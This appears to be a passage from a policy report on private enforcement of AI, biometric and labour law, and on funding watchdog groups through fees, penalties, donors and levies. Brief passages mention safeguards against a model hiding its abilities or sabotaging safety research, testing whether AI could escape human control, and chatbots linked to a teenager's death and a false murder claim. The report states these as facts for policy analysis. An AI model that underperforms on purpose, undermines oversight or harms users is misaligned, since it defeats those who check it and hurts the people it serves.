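The plaintiffs in both of those cases had to show what hidden software did to them. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, plaintiffs only need to show that a company took their fingerprints or face scans without written consent, and they usually know whether they signed a form. Many of the suits concern simple finger scanners, but the law also covers facial recognition and has produced some very large payouts.

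| Defendant | Who sued, and over what | Outcome | Time from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Users, over face recognition that suggested names for photos | $650 million settlement | About 6 years |
| Six Flags | A mother, over her 14-year-old son's fingerprint for a season pass | $36 million settlement | About 5 years |
| BNSF Railway | A truck driver, for about 45,600 drivers who scanned their fingers | $228 million verdict, then a $75 million settlement | About 5 years |
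| White Castle | A restaurant manager, for about 9,500 workers who scanned their fingers | About $9.4 million settlement | About 5 years |
| Clearview AI | The ACLU and community groups, over a face database | Limits on sales, with no damages | 2 years |
| Clearview AI | People whose photos were in the database | A 23 percent stake in the company | About 5 years |

Private lawyers brought most of these cases for a share of the winnings. In the Facebook case, the lawyers received $97.5 million and nearly 1.6 million users got about $400 each. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face data. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit was probably only one of its reasons.

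The ACLU's case comes closest to what civil society groups might do with other AI rules. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview had copied billions of photos from the internet to build a facial recognition tool for the police. The ACLU sued that May with groups that work with domestic violence survivors, immigrants and other people who might be in danger if a stranger could identify them. Under the 2022 settlement, Clearview stopped giving most private companies in the country access to its database, and it could not sell to any public body in Illinois for five years. The victims' class action took until 2025. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the victims received a share in its future value, which means they gain if the company succeeds. More than twenty state attorneys general objected to this deal.

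Companies complain that the act makes them pay huge sums for technical breaches that hurt nobody. White Castle, whose workers scanned a finger to use the restaurant's computers and see their pay, is a good example. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that every scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The majority acknowledged the concern about excessive damages and suggested that legislators address it.

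In August 2024, Illinois legislators amended the state's biometric privacy law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same company. At $1,000 a scan, a worker who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 days could have claimed $500,000 under the old reading of the law, but could claim only $1,000 under the amended version. For White Castle's 9,500 workers, the total would be $9.5 million, almost exactly what the company paid to settle. Judges disagreed about whether the change applied to suits already in court.

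The amendment addresses the strongest part of the complaint while keeping enforcement in place. A large employer that doesn't get its workers' consent still risks millions, so suing is still worthwhile. The amendment also made consent easier to get by accepting electronic signatures. The remaining objection is that a worker whose fingerprint never leaked gets $1,000. But fingerprints can't be replaced, so a rule that applied only after a leak would come too late to protect workers.

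### Accusing a frontier developer

California's SB 53 gives outsiders no such claim. Someone who thinks a frontier developer has broken its own safety framework can tell the Attorney General and the press, but the law doesn't entitle them to a decision.

The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, tried this in February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as reaching the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The group said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which its tests suggested this one couldn't do. The company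 conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute was about how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written and could change. The Midas Project found the potential violation by comparing two public documents, so outsiders can sometimes detect a breach without an inside source. But the group couldn't check OpenAI's claim that the model had limited independence, which rested partly on the judgment of OpenAI's staff. With a right to sue, the group could have asked a court to order OpenAI to hand over the tests behind that claim.

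Employee reports of dangers under SB 53 are harder to track because the law keeps them confidential. Some former employees have spoken publicly instead. In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, told New York's City Council that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless", according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified. A council hearing is not a legal complaint, however, and can't lead to a penalty under California law.

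Civil society groups had more success with charity law, which is much older. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, set out to restructure, a coalition of California groups urged the state's Attorney General to protect its charitable assets. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, both investigated. In October 2025 they allowed the restructuring on conditions, including that the nonprofit would keep control and that a safety committee could stop the release of a model. The two offices may well have acted without the coalition, but it was pressing officials who already had strong powers and were willing to use them.

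In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a policy group that had three full-time staff and had campaigned for SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. The Midas Project also received a subpoena, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that insurers then refused to cover the group.

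OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its opponents. That was a reasonable question for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring. Both groups denied taking his money. The demand for messages about a state bill went well beyond that question. The subpoenas showed other small groups what criticising a developer might cost, though they were not retaliation for complaints under SB 53, which was not yet in force. Legal bills and lost insurance raise C in the enforcer's formula, while a group that complains under SB 53 collects nothing. The act protects only employees from retaliation.

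Families have sued AI companies when a chatbot seemed to have harmed someone. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Garcia relied on ordinary negligence and product liability law rather than an AI statute. She had her son's messages, but not every family has such records. Bot Mutiny describes a suit over Google's Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl that relies on her school's logs of what she typed, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them.

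### Complaint rights in Europe

Under the EU AI Act, people can complain to a national authority even if they haven't been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act doesn't give the complainant a right to a decision or a way to challenge inaction in court.

Under European data protection law, people can sue an authority that ignores their privacy complaint for three months. This helps explain why campaigners have taken disputes about AI to privacy regulators. In March 2025 the Austrian group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of a man after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had murdered his children.

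In an early attempt to use the AI Act itself, civil liberties groups appealed to the European Commission over a Hungarian law. The law, passed in March 2025, allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Budapest's Pride march. The groups argued that this broke the act's ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places, which had applied since February. The main question was whether a system that checks police images shortly after an event counts as "real-time". The Commission said it was assessing the Hungarian law.

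The groups went to Brussels because the normal route would have required a Hungarian authority to rule against its own government. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, which left people in those countries unsure where to complain.

Only the Commission can enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can file a formal complaint with the Commission, and a panel of independent experts can alert it to serious risks. A safety group has neither right, though it can write to the Commission like anyone else. The Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and it could not fine developers of these models until August 2026.

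The EU AI Act's most useful right for job and loan applicants is the right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that harms them. This right depends on rules for high-risk systems that the EU has agreed to delay. Until those rules apply, applicants in Paris or Warsaw are better off relying on older discrimination and privacy law, much like applicants in Chicago.

### Fairness and safety rules compared

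Private plaintiffs have won money or changes to products when they could see the harm, name a victim, get the evidence and expect a remedy worth the cost of suing. The table applies these conditions to the rules above.

| Rule | Can outsiders see the harm or breach? | Is there a victim? | Who holds the evidence? | What could a private suit win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric consent | Yes, usually | Each person scanned | Mostly the plaintiff | $1,000 or $5,000 each, and legal costs |
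| Bans on discrimination by software | The refusal, but seldom the reason | Each person wrongly refused | Mostly the vendor | Damages, changes to the product, and legal costs |
| New York City's bias audits | Only if the employer uses a covered tool | Applicants, but no harm is needed for a breach | The employer | Nothing, as only the city can enforce it |
| California's frontier safety rules | Rarely | Nobody, until an accident | The developer | Nothing, except over retaliation against staff |
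| Ordinary law on dangerous products | Yes | The injured user or their family | The user and the company | Damages |

Private suits generally work better for fairness rules than for safety rules. Under either kind of rule, though, they work better when someone has been harmed than when a procedure has been skipped. New York City's audit law is a fairness rule, but it has most of the weaknesses of a safety rule because it requires employers to follow a procedure and applicants can't tell whether an employer has skipped it. In the chatbot suits, which are about safety, a particular person was hurt, and that gives them most of the strengths of a discrimination case.

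The Workday case shows how much evidence matters even when the other conditions are met. It has thousands of willing plaintiffs, capable lawyers and a large company that could pay, but the plaintiffs lack the one column of data their age claim needs. A regulator could have required Workday to collect that data.

Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in hiring and other job decisions. Failing to do so is itself a civil rights violation against the person who wasn't told (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). That person can take the violation to the state's human rights department and then to court, without proving that the software was biased. However, an applicant who receives no notice still has to find out that the employer used AI, and the state has postponed the detailed rules on what a notice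 must contain.

Legislators could not easily do the same for a skipped biological weapons test, because a developer doesn't owe the test to anyone in particular. They could still offer a fixed reward to whoever proves the developer skipped it, most likely an employee.

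## Financial records: other ways of paying independent enforcers

Most private AI cases so far reached court because lawyers expected a share of the winnings or a fee from the losing side. Nobody can win money over a missing bias audit or a skipped safety test, so a group that wants to catch such breaches needs another source of income. HUD funded the fair housing groups, then tried to withdraw the money. Money from other sources doesn't pass through an agency that the group may have to sue, but any funder can stop paying, and each is more willing to fund some cases than others.

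### Fees from losing defendants

Under a fee-shifting law, lawyers collect their fees after the plaintiff wins. They list their hours, and the judge multiplies the reasonable ones by the local rate for similar work. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that nonprofit lawyers can claim the same rate as private firms, though they earn far less. A staff lawyer may cost a group $75 an hour and bring in $350 for each hour of a winning case. The group can use the difference to pay for testers and cases that fail.

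The Supreme Court held in 1992 that judges can't increase a fee award to compensate lawyers for the risk of losing. A private firm that could bill other clients $350 an hour therefore earns an average of $175 an hour on a case it has an even chance of winning, so uncertain cases fall to groups with cheaper lawyers or other funding.

*Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001) made it harder for plaintiffs to recover legal fees even when they get the change they sued for. Buckhannon ran care homes that failed a state inspection because some residents couldn't have left a burning building without help. It sued under the Fair Housing Act and disability law, and state legislators repealed the requirement that residents be able to leave on their own before the case went to trial. Most federal appeals courts at the time would have made the state pay Buckhannon's lawyers because the suit was the catalyst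 for the repeal. The Supreme Court rejected that theory 5–4, so a plaintiff must now get a judgment or a court-enforced settlement to collect fees.

The majority wanted to spare judges a second round of litigation over why a defendant had changed its conduct. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that a defendant could fight for years, give in just before judgment and leave the plaintiff with the bill. This is easy to do with software. A tenant-screening company could switch off a disputed feature the week before trial, and if the tenants had asked only for an order to stop using it, they would have no case left and no claim to fees. If they had also asked for damages, the case would continue.

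Catherine Albiston and Laura Beth Nielsen surveyed 221 public interest organisations and reported in 2007 that the ruling had made settlements harder and lawyers less willing to take cases, especially large ones against government bodies. Those are the groups' own impressions, and nobody can count the suits that lawyers turned down. In 2025 the Court went further and denied fees to Virginia drivers who had won a temporary order before the state repealed the law they were challenging. That could hurt groups that sue agencies over funding. For example, the 2025 order that made HUD release its grant money lapsed once HUD had done so, and the groups may have to pay their own legal costs as a result.

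Legislators can restore the catalyst rule, as Congress did for public records requests in 2007. California's Supreme Court kept the rule for state law in 2004, provided the plaintiff first tried to settle. A state AI law could also include the rule.

### Penalties that workers collect for California

California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) lets workers sue their employers for penalties that otherwise only the state could collect. A worker first sends a notice to the state and the employer, and the state has 65 days to say whether it will investigate. If it doesn't, the worker can sue on behalf of themselves and their colleagues. Arbitration clauses, which stop many class actions, don't stop these suits altogether. If the suit succeeds, the employer pays the worker's lawyers.

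The state originally kept 75 percent of the penalties. A 2024 reform raised the workers' share from 25 to 35 percent, according to Mondaq's *A New Day in the Life of a PAGA Action*. If an employer underpays 200 workers for a year of 26 pay periods, at the basic penalty of $100 per worker per period, the maximum penalty is $520,000. The state would get $338,000 of that and each worker $910.

Lawyers filed 11 notices in 2006, 1,606 in 2013 and 7,780 in 2023, according to the *Private Attorneys General Act Review* (2025). The state's income from penalties rose from $5 million in the 2009–10 budget year to more than $88 million in 2019. This growth did not depend on grants, so no agency could have stopped it by withholding money.

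The quality of the filings is less impressive. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons in Support of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) counts 8,846 notices in the year to June 2025, 24 percent of them from five law firms. Many repeat the same boilerplate. One firm sent 409 notices and reported 63 lawsuits, and another sent 222 and reported five. The agency suspects that some lawyers use the notice to extract a quick settlement for one worker and a fee for themselves. It also complains that lawyers leave lawsuits unreported, which may explain some of the gap between notices and lawsuits. When it told lawyers to correct 178 defective notices, they abandoned about a quarter of them. In August the agency was still revising its proposed rules on notices (California Labor and Workforce Development Agency, 2026).

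Business groups make a sharper criticism, that workers get less from PAGA suits than from state wage claims. *California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004* (2024), which a restaurant trade association hosts, reports an average payment of $1,264 per worker in PAGA court cases and $3,613 in wage claims that the state decides. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people usually file a wage claim when an employer owes them money, while a PAGA penalty covers a whole workforce, including people who lost very little.

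Legislators passed the 2024 reform to head off a ballot measure that would have repealed the act. Workers can now generally sue only over violations they suffered themselves, though clients of qualifying nonprofit legal aid groups can still sue over violations they didn't suffer. Employers who took all reasonable steps to comply pay at most 15 percent of the penalty, and small firms can fix violations under the state's supervision. An employer that fixes a violation must still pay reasonable legal fees, so lawyers don't face the problem that *Buckhannon* created. Bloomberg Government's *California Labor Law Fix Makes Little Sense for Large Employers* criticizes this requirement. The state collected $916,000 for workers through early resolution in the first year, according to CalChamber (2025), the state's main business lobby. Maatman and Riley, whose firm defends employers, report in *DMCAR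 Trend #10* that notices kept rising, from 9,464 in 2024 to nearly 9,900 in 2025.

Politicians have used the state's share of the money for other purposes. In 2009–10 California moved $11.7 million of it into the general budget, more than twice that year's penalties, according to the State of California's *Secretary for Labor and Workforce Development Agency* (2011). CalMatters reported in 2024 that the state had left $197 million unspent in 2022–23 and had borrowed $107 million in 2020 and $125 million in 2024, while 47,000 wage claims waited for a decision. The state lent out another $400 million in a later budget. The state auditor blamed the backlog partly on slow hiring and low salaries, so more money alone would not have cleared it.

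PAGA may already cover frontier developers' violations of SB 53's whistleblower protections, because those protections are part of the Labor Code. If a developer made fifty safety staff sign an unlawful gag clause, a year of basic penalties would come to $130,000. That is a small sum for the developer but enough to interest a lawyer who also expects fees.

### Settlements

Settlements can pay for some independent enforcement, but not all of it. In 2016 the National Fair Housing Alliance and 20 member groups sued the mortgage company Fannie Mae, accusing it of neglecting foreclosed homes in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. They settled in 2022 for $53 million, close to a full year of funding for HUD's grant programme.

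Much of that money was never meant for enforcement. The National Fair Housing Alliance passed $4.2 million of settlement funds to affected communities in 2023, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Two years later it was still paying out Fannie Mae money for uses including home repairs and help with deposits. Defendants more readily agree to help a neighbourhood than to fund another investigation.

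The National Fair Housing Alliance's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists unaudited revenue of $9.7 million and expenses of $14.6 million. Litigation and settlements are one of eleven kinds of income, none of which exceeded 29 percent of the total, so cases brought in at most $2.8 million. Impala, a charity database, shows a similar shortfall of $4.9 million for 2024. Some of the shortfall is probably planned, since a charity records a large settlement when it arrives and spends it over several years. Even so, the alliance's net assets fell from $19.6 million to $14.7 million in a year, and three more years like that would use them up.

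Public enforcers funded by settlements have the same problem. The fund that holds California's share of state fraud settlements took in $140.6 million in 2023–24, but the State of California's *Department of Justice* budget projected income of about $3.1 million in each of the next two years and spending of $27 million to $30 million. The fund can cover that spending only by saving. But legislators are tempted to use savings, and they arranged to borrow $130 million and then $150 million from another of the department's settlement funds.

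Groups funded by settlements earn more from cases against rich defendants with many victims. A group that is short of cash may also be tempted to accept a poor offer in a good case.

### Members and small donors

Members can fund enforcement when cases are cheap to bring. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which complained about ChatGPT's false murder story, takes most of its cases to regulators. Because regulators can investigate, noyb doesn't need the expert witnesses and years of document requests involved in a case like the one against Workday.

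According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the group had 20 staff, spent €1.28 million and took in €1.56 million. About 5,200 supporting members paid €506,000, or roughly €97 each, and one-off gifts from individuals and small firms brought in €656,000. Fees and gifts together would have covered 91 percent of its spending. Members' fees were also steady, rising only 3 percent from the figure in noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), while one-off gifts rose 15 percent and project grants doubled.

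noyb receives some public money, including €25,000 a year from the City of Vienna and a grant from Austria's social affairs ministry, but none from the privacy regulators. It has sued two of them in Germany for leaving complaints undecided for almost four years, and complained to the European Commission about budget cuts at Austria's privacy regulator.

noyb's weakness is that it can't make regulators work quickly. It filed 21 complaints in 2025 and had 460 cases pending. France fined the publisher of *Vanity Fair* €750,000 almost six years after noyb complained about its cookie banner. By noyb's count, European privacy authorities imposed a fine in only 1.3 percent of their cases from 2018 to 2023. noyb's cases have led to about €2 billion in fines, but none of that money appears in its income, so its members fund the cases while the fines go elsewhere.

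Suing a well-known company helps a group attract donors. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom had a net gain of 355 regular donors, bringing its total to 3,591, and its *Supporters & finances* attributes part of that gain to its lawsuit against Meta. A group that monitored OpenAI or Google could probably recruit donors in the same way, but one that checked whether mid-sized employers had posted their bias audits would find it harder.

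### Foundations and large donors

AI watchdogs and evaluators rely heavily on foundations and wealthy individuals. METR, one such evaluator, tests how well AI systems can act on their own and whether they might escape human control. It can publish its findings but cannot enforce rules. METR has accepted no money from AI companies and refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier companies. Its donors include several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. No single source supplied half or more of its $13.6 million revenue in 2025, according to Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*.

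These rules don't make METR fully independent of the companies. It uses large amounts of free computing on their models, and it needs their permission to see anything the public can't. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both. Hiring also makes independence expensive, because METR has to compete directly with the labs for talent, as its founder, Barnes, describes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

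Donors can also have ties to AI companies. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's findings. But a ban on gifts from companies and their employees doesn't cover shareholders. A strict ban on shareholders' money might leave little funding, because many of the field's rich donors made their money in technology.

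Foundations pay before any case is won, so their money suits new kinds of testing and cases that may lose. But their grants tend to last one to three years. Unlike HUD, which had to explain itself to a judge, a foundation's board can change its priorities without giving a reason that a court could review.

### Investors in lawsuits

Litigation funders pay a plaintiff's costs in return for part of the winnings, and get nothing if the case fails. According to the consultancy Westfleet, they committed about $2.3 billion to American commercial cases in 2024. Almost none of the AI cases would interest them.

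Suppose a funder puts $500,000 into a discrimination suit that will take three years and has a 40 percent chance of success. To earn 20 percent a year, it needs an average payout of $864,000, which means $2.16 million if the suit wins. If the funder receives 30 percent of the damages, the damages must reach $7.2 million. SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, and the ACLU's suit against Clearview sought no damages. Investors would be more interested in claims under the Illinois biometric law, which already attract private lawyers.

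Investors may also want a say in settlements. Burford Capital put about $140 million into the food distributor Sysco's price-fixing suits against meat suppliers, then went to arbitration to stop Sysco from accepting settlements that Burford thought too low. A civil rights group is more likely to face pressure to take cash instead of changes to the software. European rules on consumer group actions forbid funders from influencing such decisions. noyb is preparing what could be its first case under those rules.

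Congress could make litigation funding unprofitable. In 2025 senators tried to add a special tax on funders' profits to the budget law, but it was removed on procedural grounds.

### Money from the companies

A company can pay an outside auditor to check it, as Illinois will require of frontier developers from 2028. The payments are regular, and the auditor gets access that no civil society group has. However, an auditor who finds too many problems may not get next year's contract.

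In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 233 of 473 factories, picked at random. A central fund paid these factories' auditors a fixed fee, a lottery decided who audited whom, and other engineers rechecked some of the readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories themselves polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the method of payment may explain only part of the improvement. A legislature that requires AI audits could make all of these changes.

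AI research groups have also had difficulties with company money. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists paid work for xAI and Anthropic. But when OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, the contract kept Epoch from disclosing the funding until OpenAI had published a record score on the test. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

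Fair housing groups take industry money too. The National Fair Housing Alliance lists Wells Fargo, State Farm, Zillow and the Mortgage Bankers Association among its funders, and it has a three-year contract to train a major insurer in auditing algorithms. In 2012 the alliance filed a complaint against Wells Fargo over foreclosed homes, so taking a company's money doesn't necessarily mean a group has kept quiet about that company or will do so later. But a critic could reasonably ask whether the alliance would sue the insurer it has a contract with.

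A levy avoids a direct financial link between a company and its checker, because every firm pays by formula. California charges employers a fee along with their workers' compensation insurance. The fee raised $159.5 million for labour enforcement in 2023–24 and paid for two-thirds of the state Labor Commissioner's work, according to the State of California's *Department of Industrial Relations* budget. The fund that receives PAGA penalties paid for another 15 percent of that work. A levy of 0.01 percent on an AI developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough to fund five groups of the size worked out below.

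If an agency hands out the money, the groups are in the same position as HUD's grantees were. California's utilities commission makes electricity companies pay consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. The groups don't have to rely on grants, but the commission decides which contributions were substantial. A levy for AI enforcement would need a board that the agency can't dismiss and a fixed formula for the amount.

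| Source | How steadily it pays | Cases it favours | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from losing defendants | In lumps, years later | Strong claims that reach judgment | Courts, legislators, or a defendant who gives in early |
| Shared penalties | Steadily, once many cases are running | Easily proved breaches affecting many people | Legislators or voters |
| Settlements | Rarely, but in large sums | Rich defendants with many victims | Defendants who refuse to settle |
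| Members | Steadily, in small sums | Well-known companies | Thousands of people, one at a time |
| Foundations and large donors | For a few years at a time | Research, testing and new legal theories | A few boards or individuals |
| Investors | In advance, for one case | Damages in the millions | The investor, or legislators |
| Audit fees | Yearly | Checks that the company has to buy | The company |
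| Levies | Yearly | Whatever the distributing body chooses | Legislators and that body |

### A budget for eight people

A hypothetical group tests AI systems and sues over what it finds. Every figure below is an assumption, though the group is the size of the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and its members pay about what noyb's do.

| Yearly spending | | Yearly income | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lawyers | $330,000 | Largest foundation | $350,000 |
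| Two engineers | $280,000 | Other foundations and large gifts | $250,000 |
| Two investigators | $160,000 | 1,500 members at $100 | $150,000 |
| Director, who also raises money | $110,000 | Fee awards and settlements | $250,000 |
| Experts, computing and court costs | $60,000 | | |
| Rent, insurance and the rest | $60,000 | | |
| Total | $1,000,000 | Total | $1,000,000 |

If each case takes 1,200 hours of the lawyers' time and judges allow $350 an hour, a fee award or equivalent settlement would bring in $420,000. The group would need three of these every five years to average $250,000 a year. If half of its cases succeed, it would have to finish six in that time. If each case lasts three years, the group would have three or four running at once, which would take about a third of its lawyers' working hours.

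The group could not support itself on fees alone. If each lawyer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, its million dollars buys 4,500 hours at $222 each, including everyone else's salary. A win pays $350 an hour and a loss pays nothing, so the group breaks even only if it wins 63 percent of its cases and its lawyers do no other work. At $500 an hour, which is possible in an expensive city, it would need to win 44 percent. A group that took only safe cases might reach either rate, but it would do little to test new law.

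A new group would get no fees for its first three years and would need $750,000 from other sources to cover the gap. If it brought six cases, each with an even chance of success, there would be about one chance in nine that no more than one succeeded, which would leave the group at least $830,000 short over five years. If the defendant in one of its three expected successes changed its software before judgment and so owed nothing, average income from cases would fall to $168,000 a year. To make up the difference, the group would have to finish nine cases instead of six.

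If the largest foundation left without notice and the group needed 18 months to replace it, the group would lose $525,000 and need a reserve of about six months' spending to avoid layoffs. Perhaps two cases would end in that time, with a one-in-four chance that neither pays. Covering that risk too would add $375,000, bringing the reserve to $900,000, or almost eleven months' spending. The group would need nine years to build this reserve if it saved $100,000 a year. noyb had a surplus of about €281,000 in 2025 but only €56,000 the year before.

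Until then, the foundation has some of the power that HUD had over its grantees. If suing a company the foundation likes adds a 10 percent risk of losing the $350,000, the expected cost of the case rises by $35,000. In the earlier example of an $80,000 case, the group would then need about a 57 percent chance of winning, up from 40 percent. If the group spread its income so that no funder gave more than $200,000 a year, the extra cost would fall to $20,000, and the reserve needed to survive a funder's departure would fall from $525,000 to $300,000.
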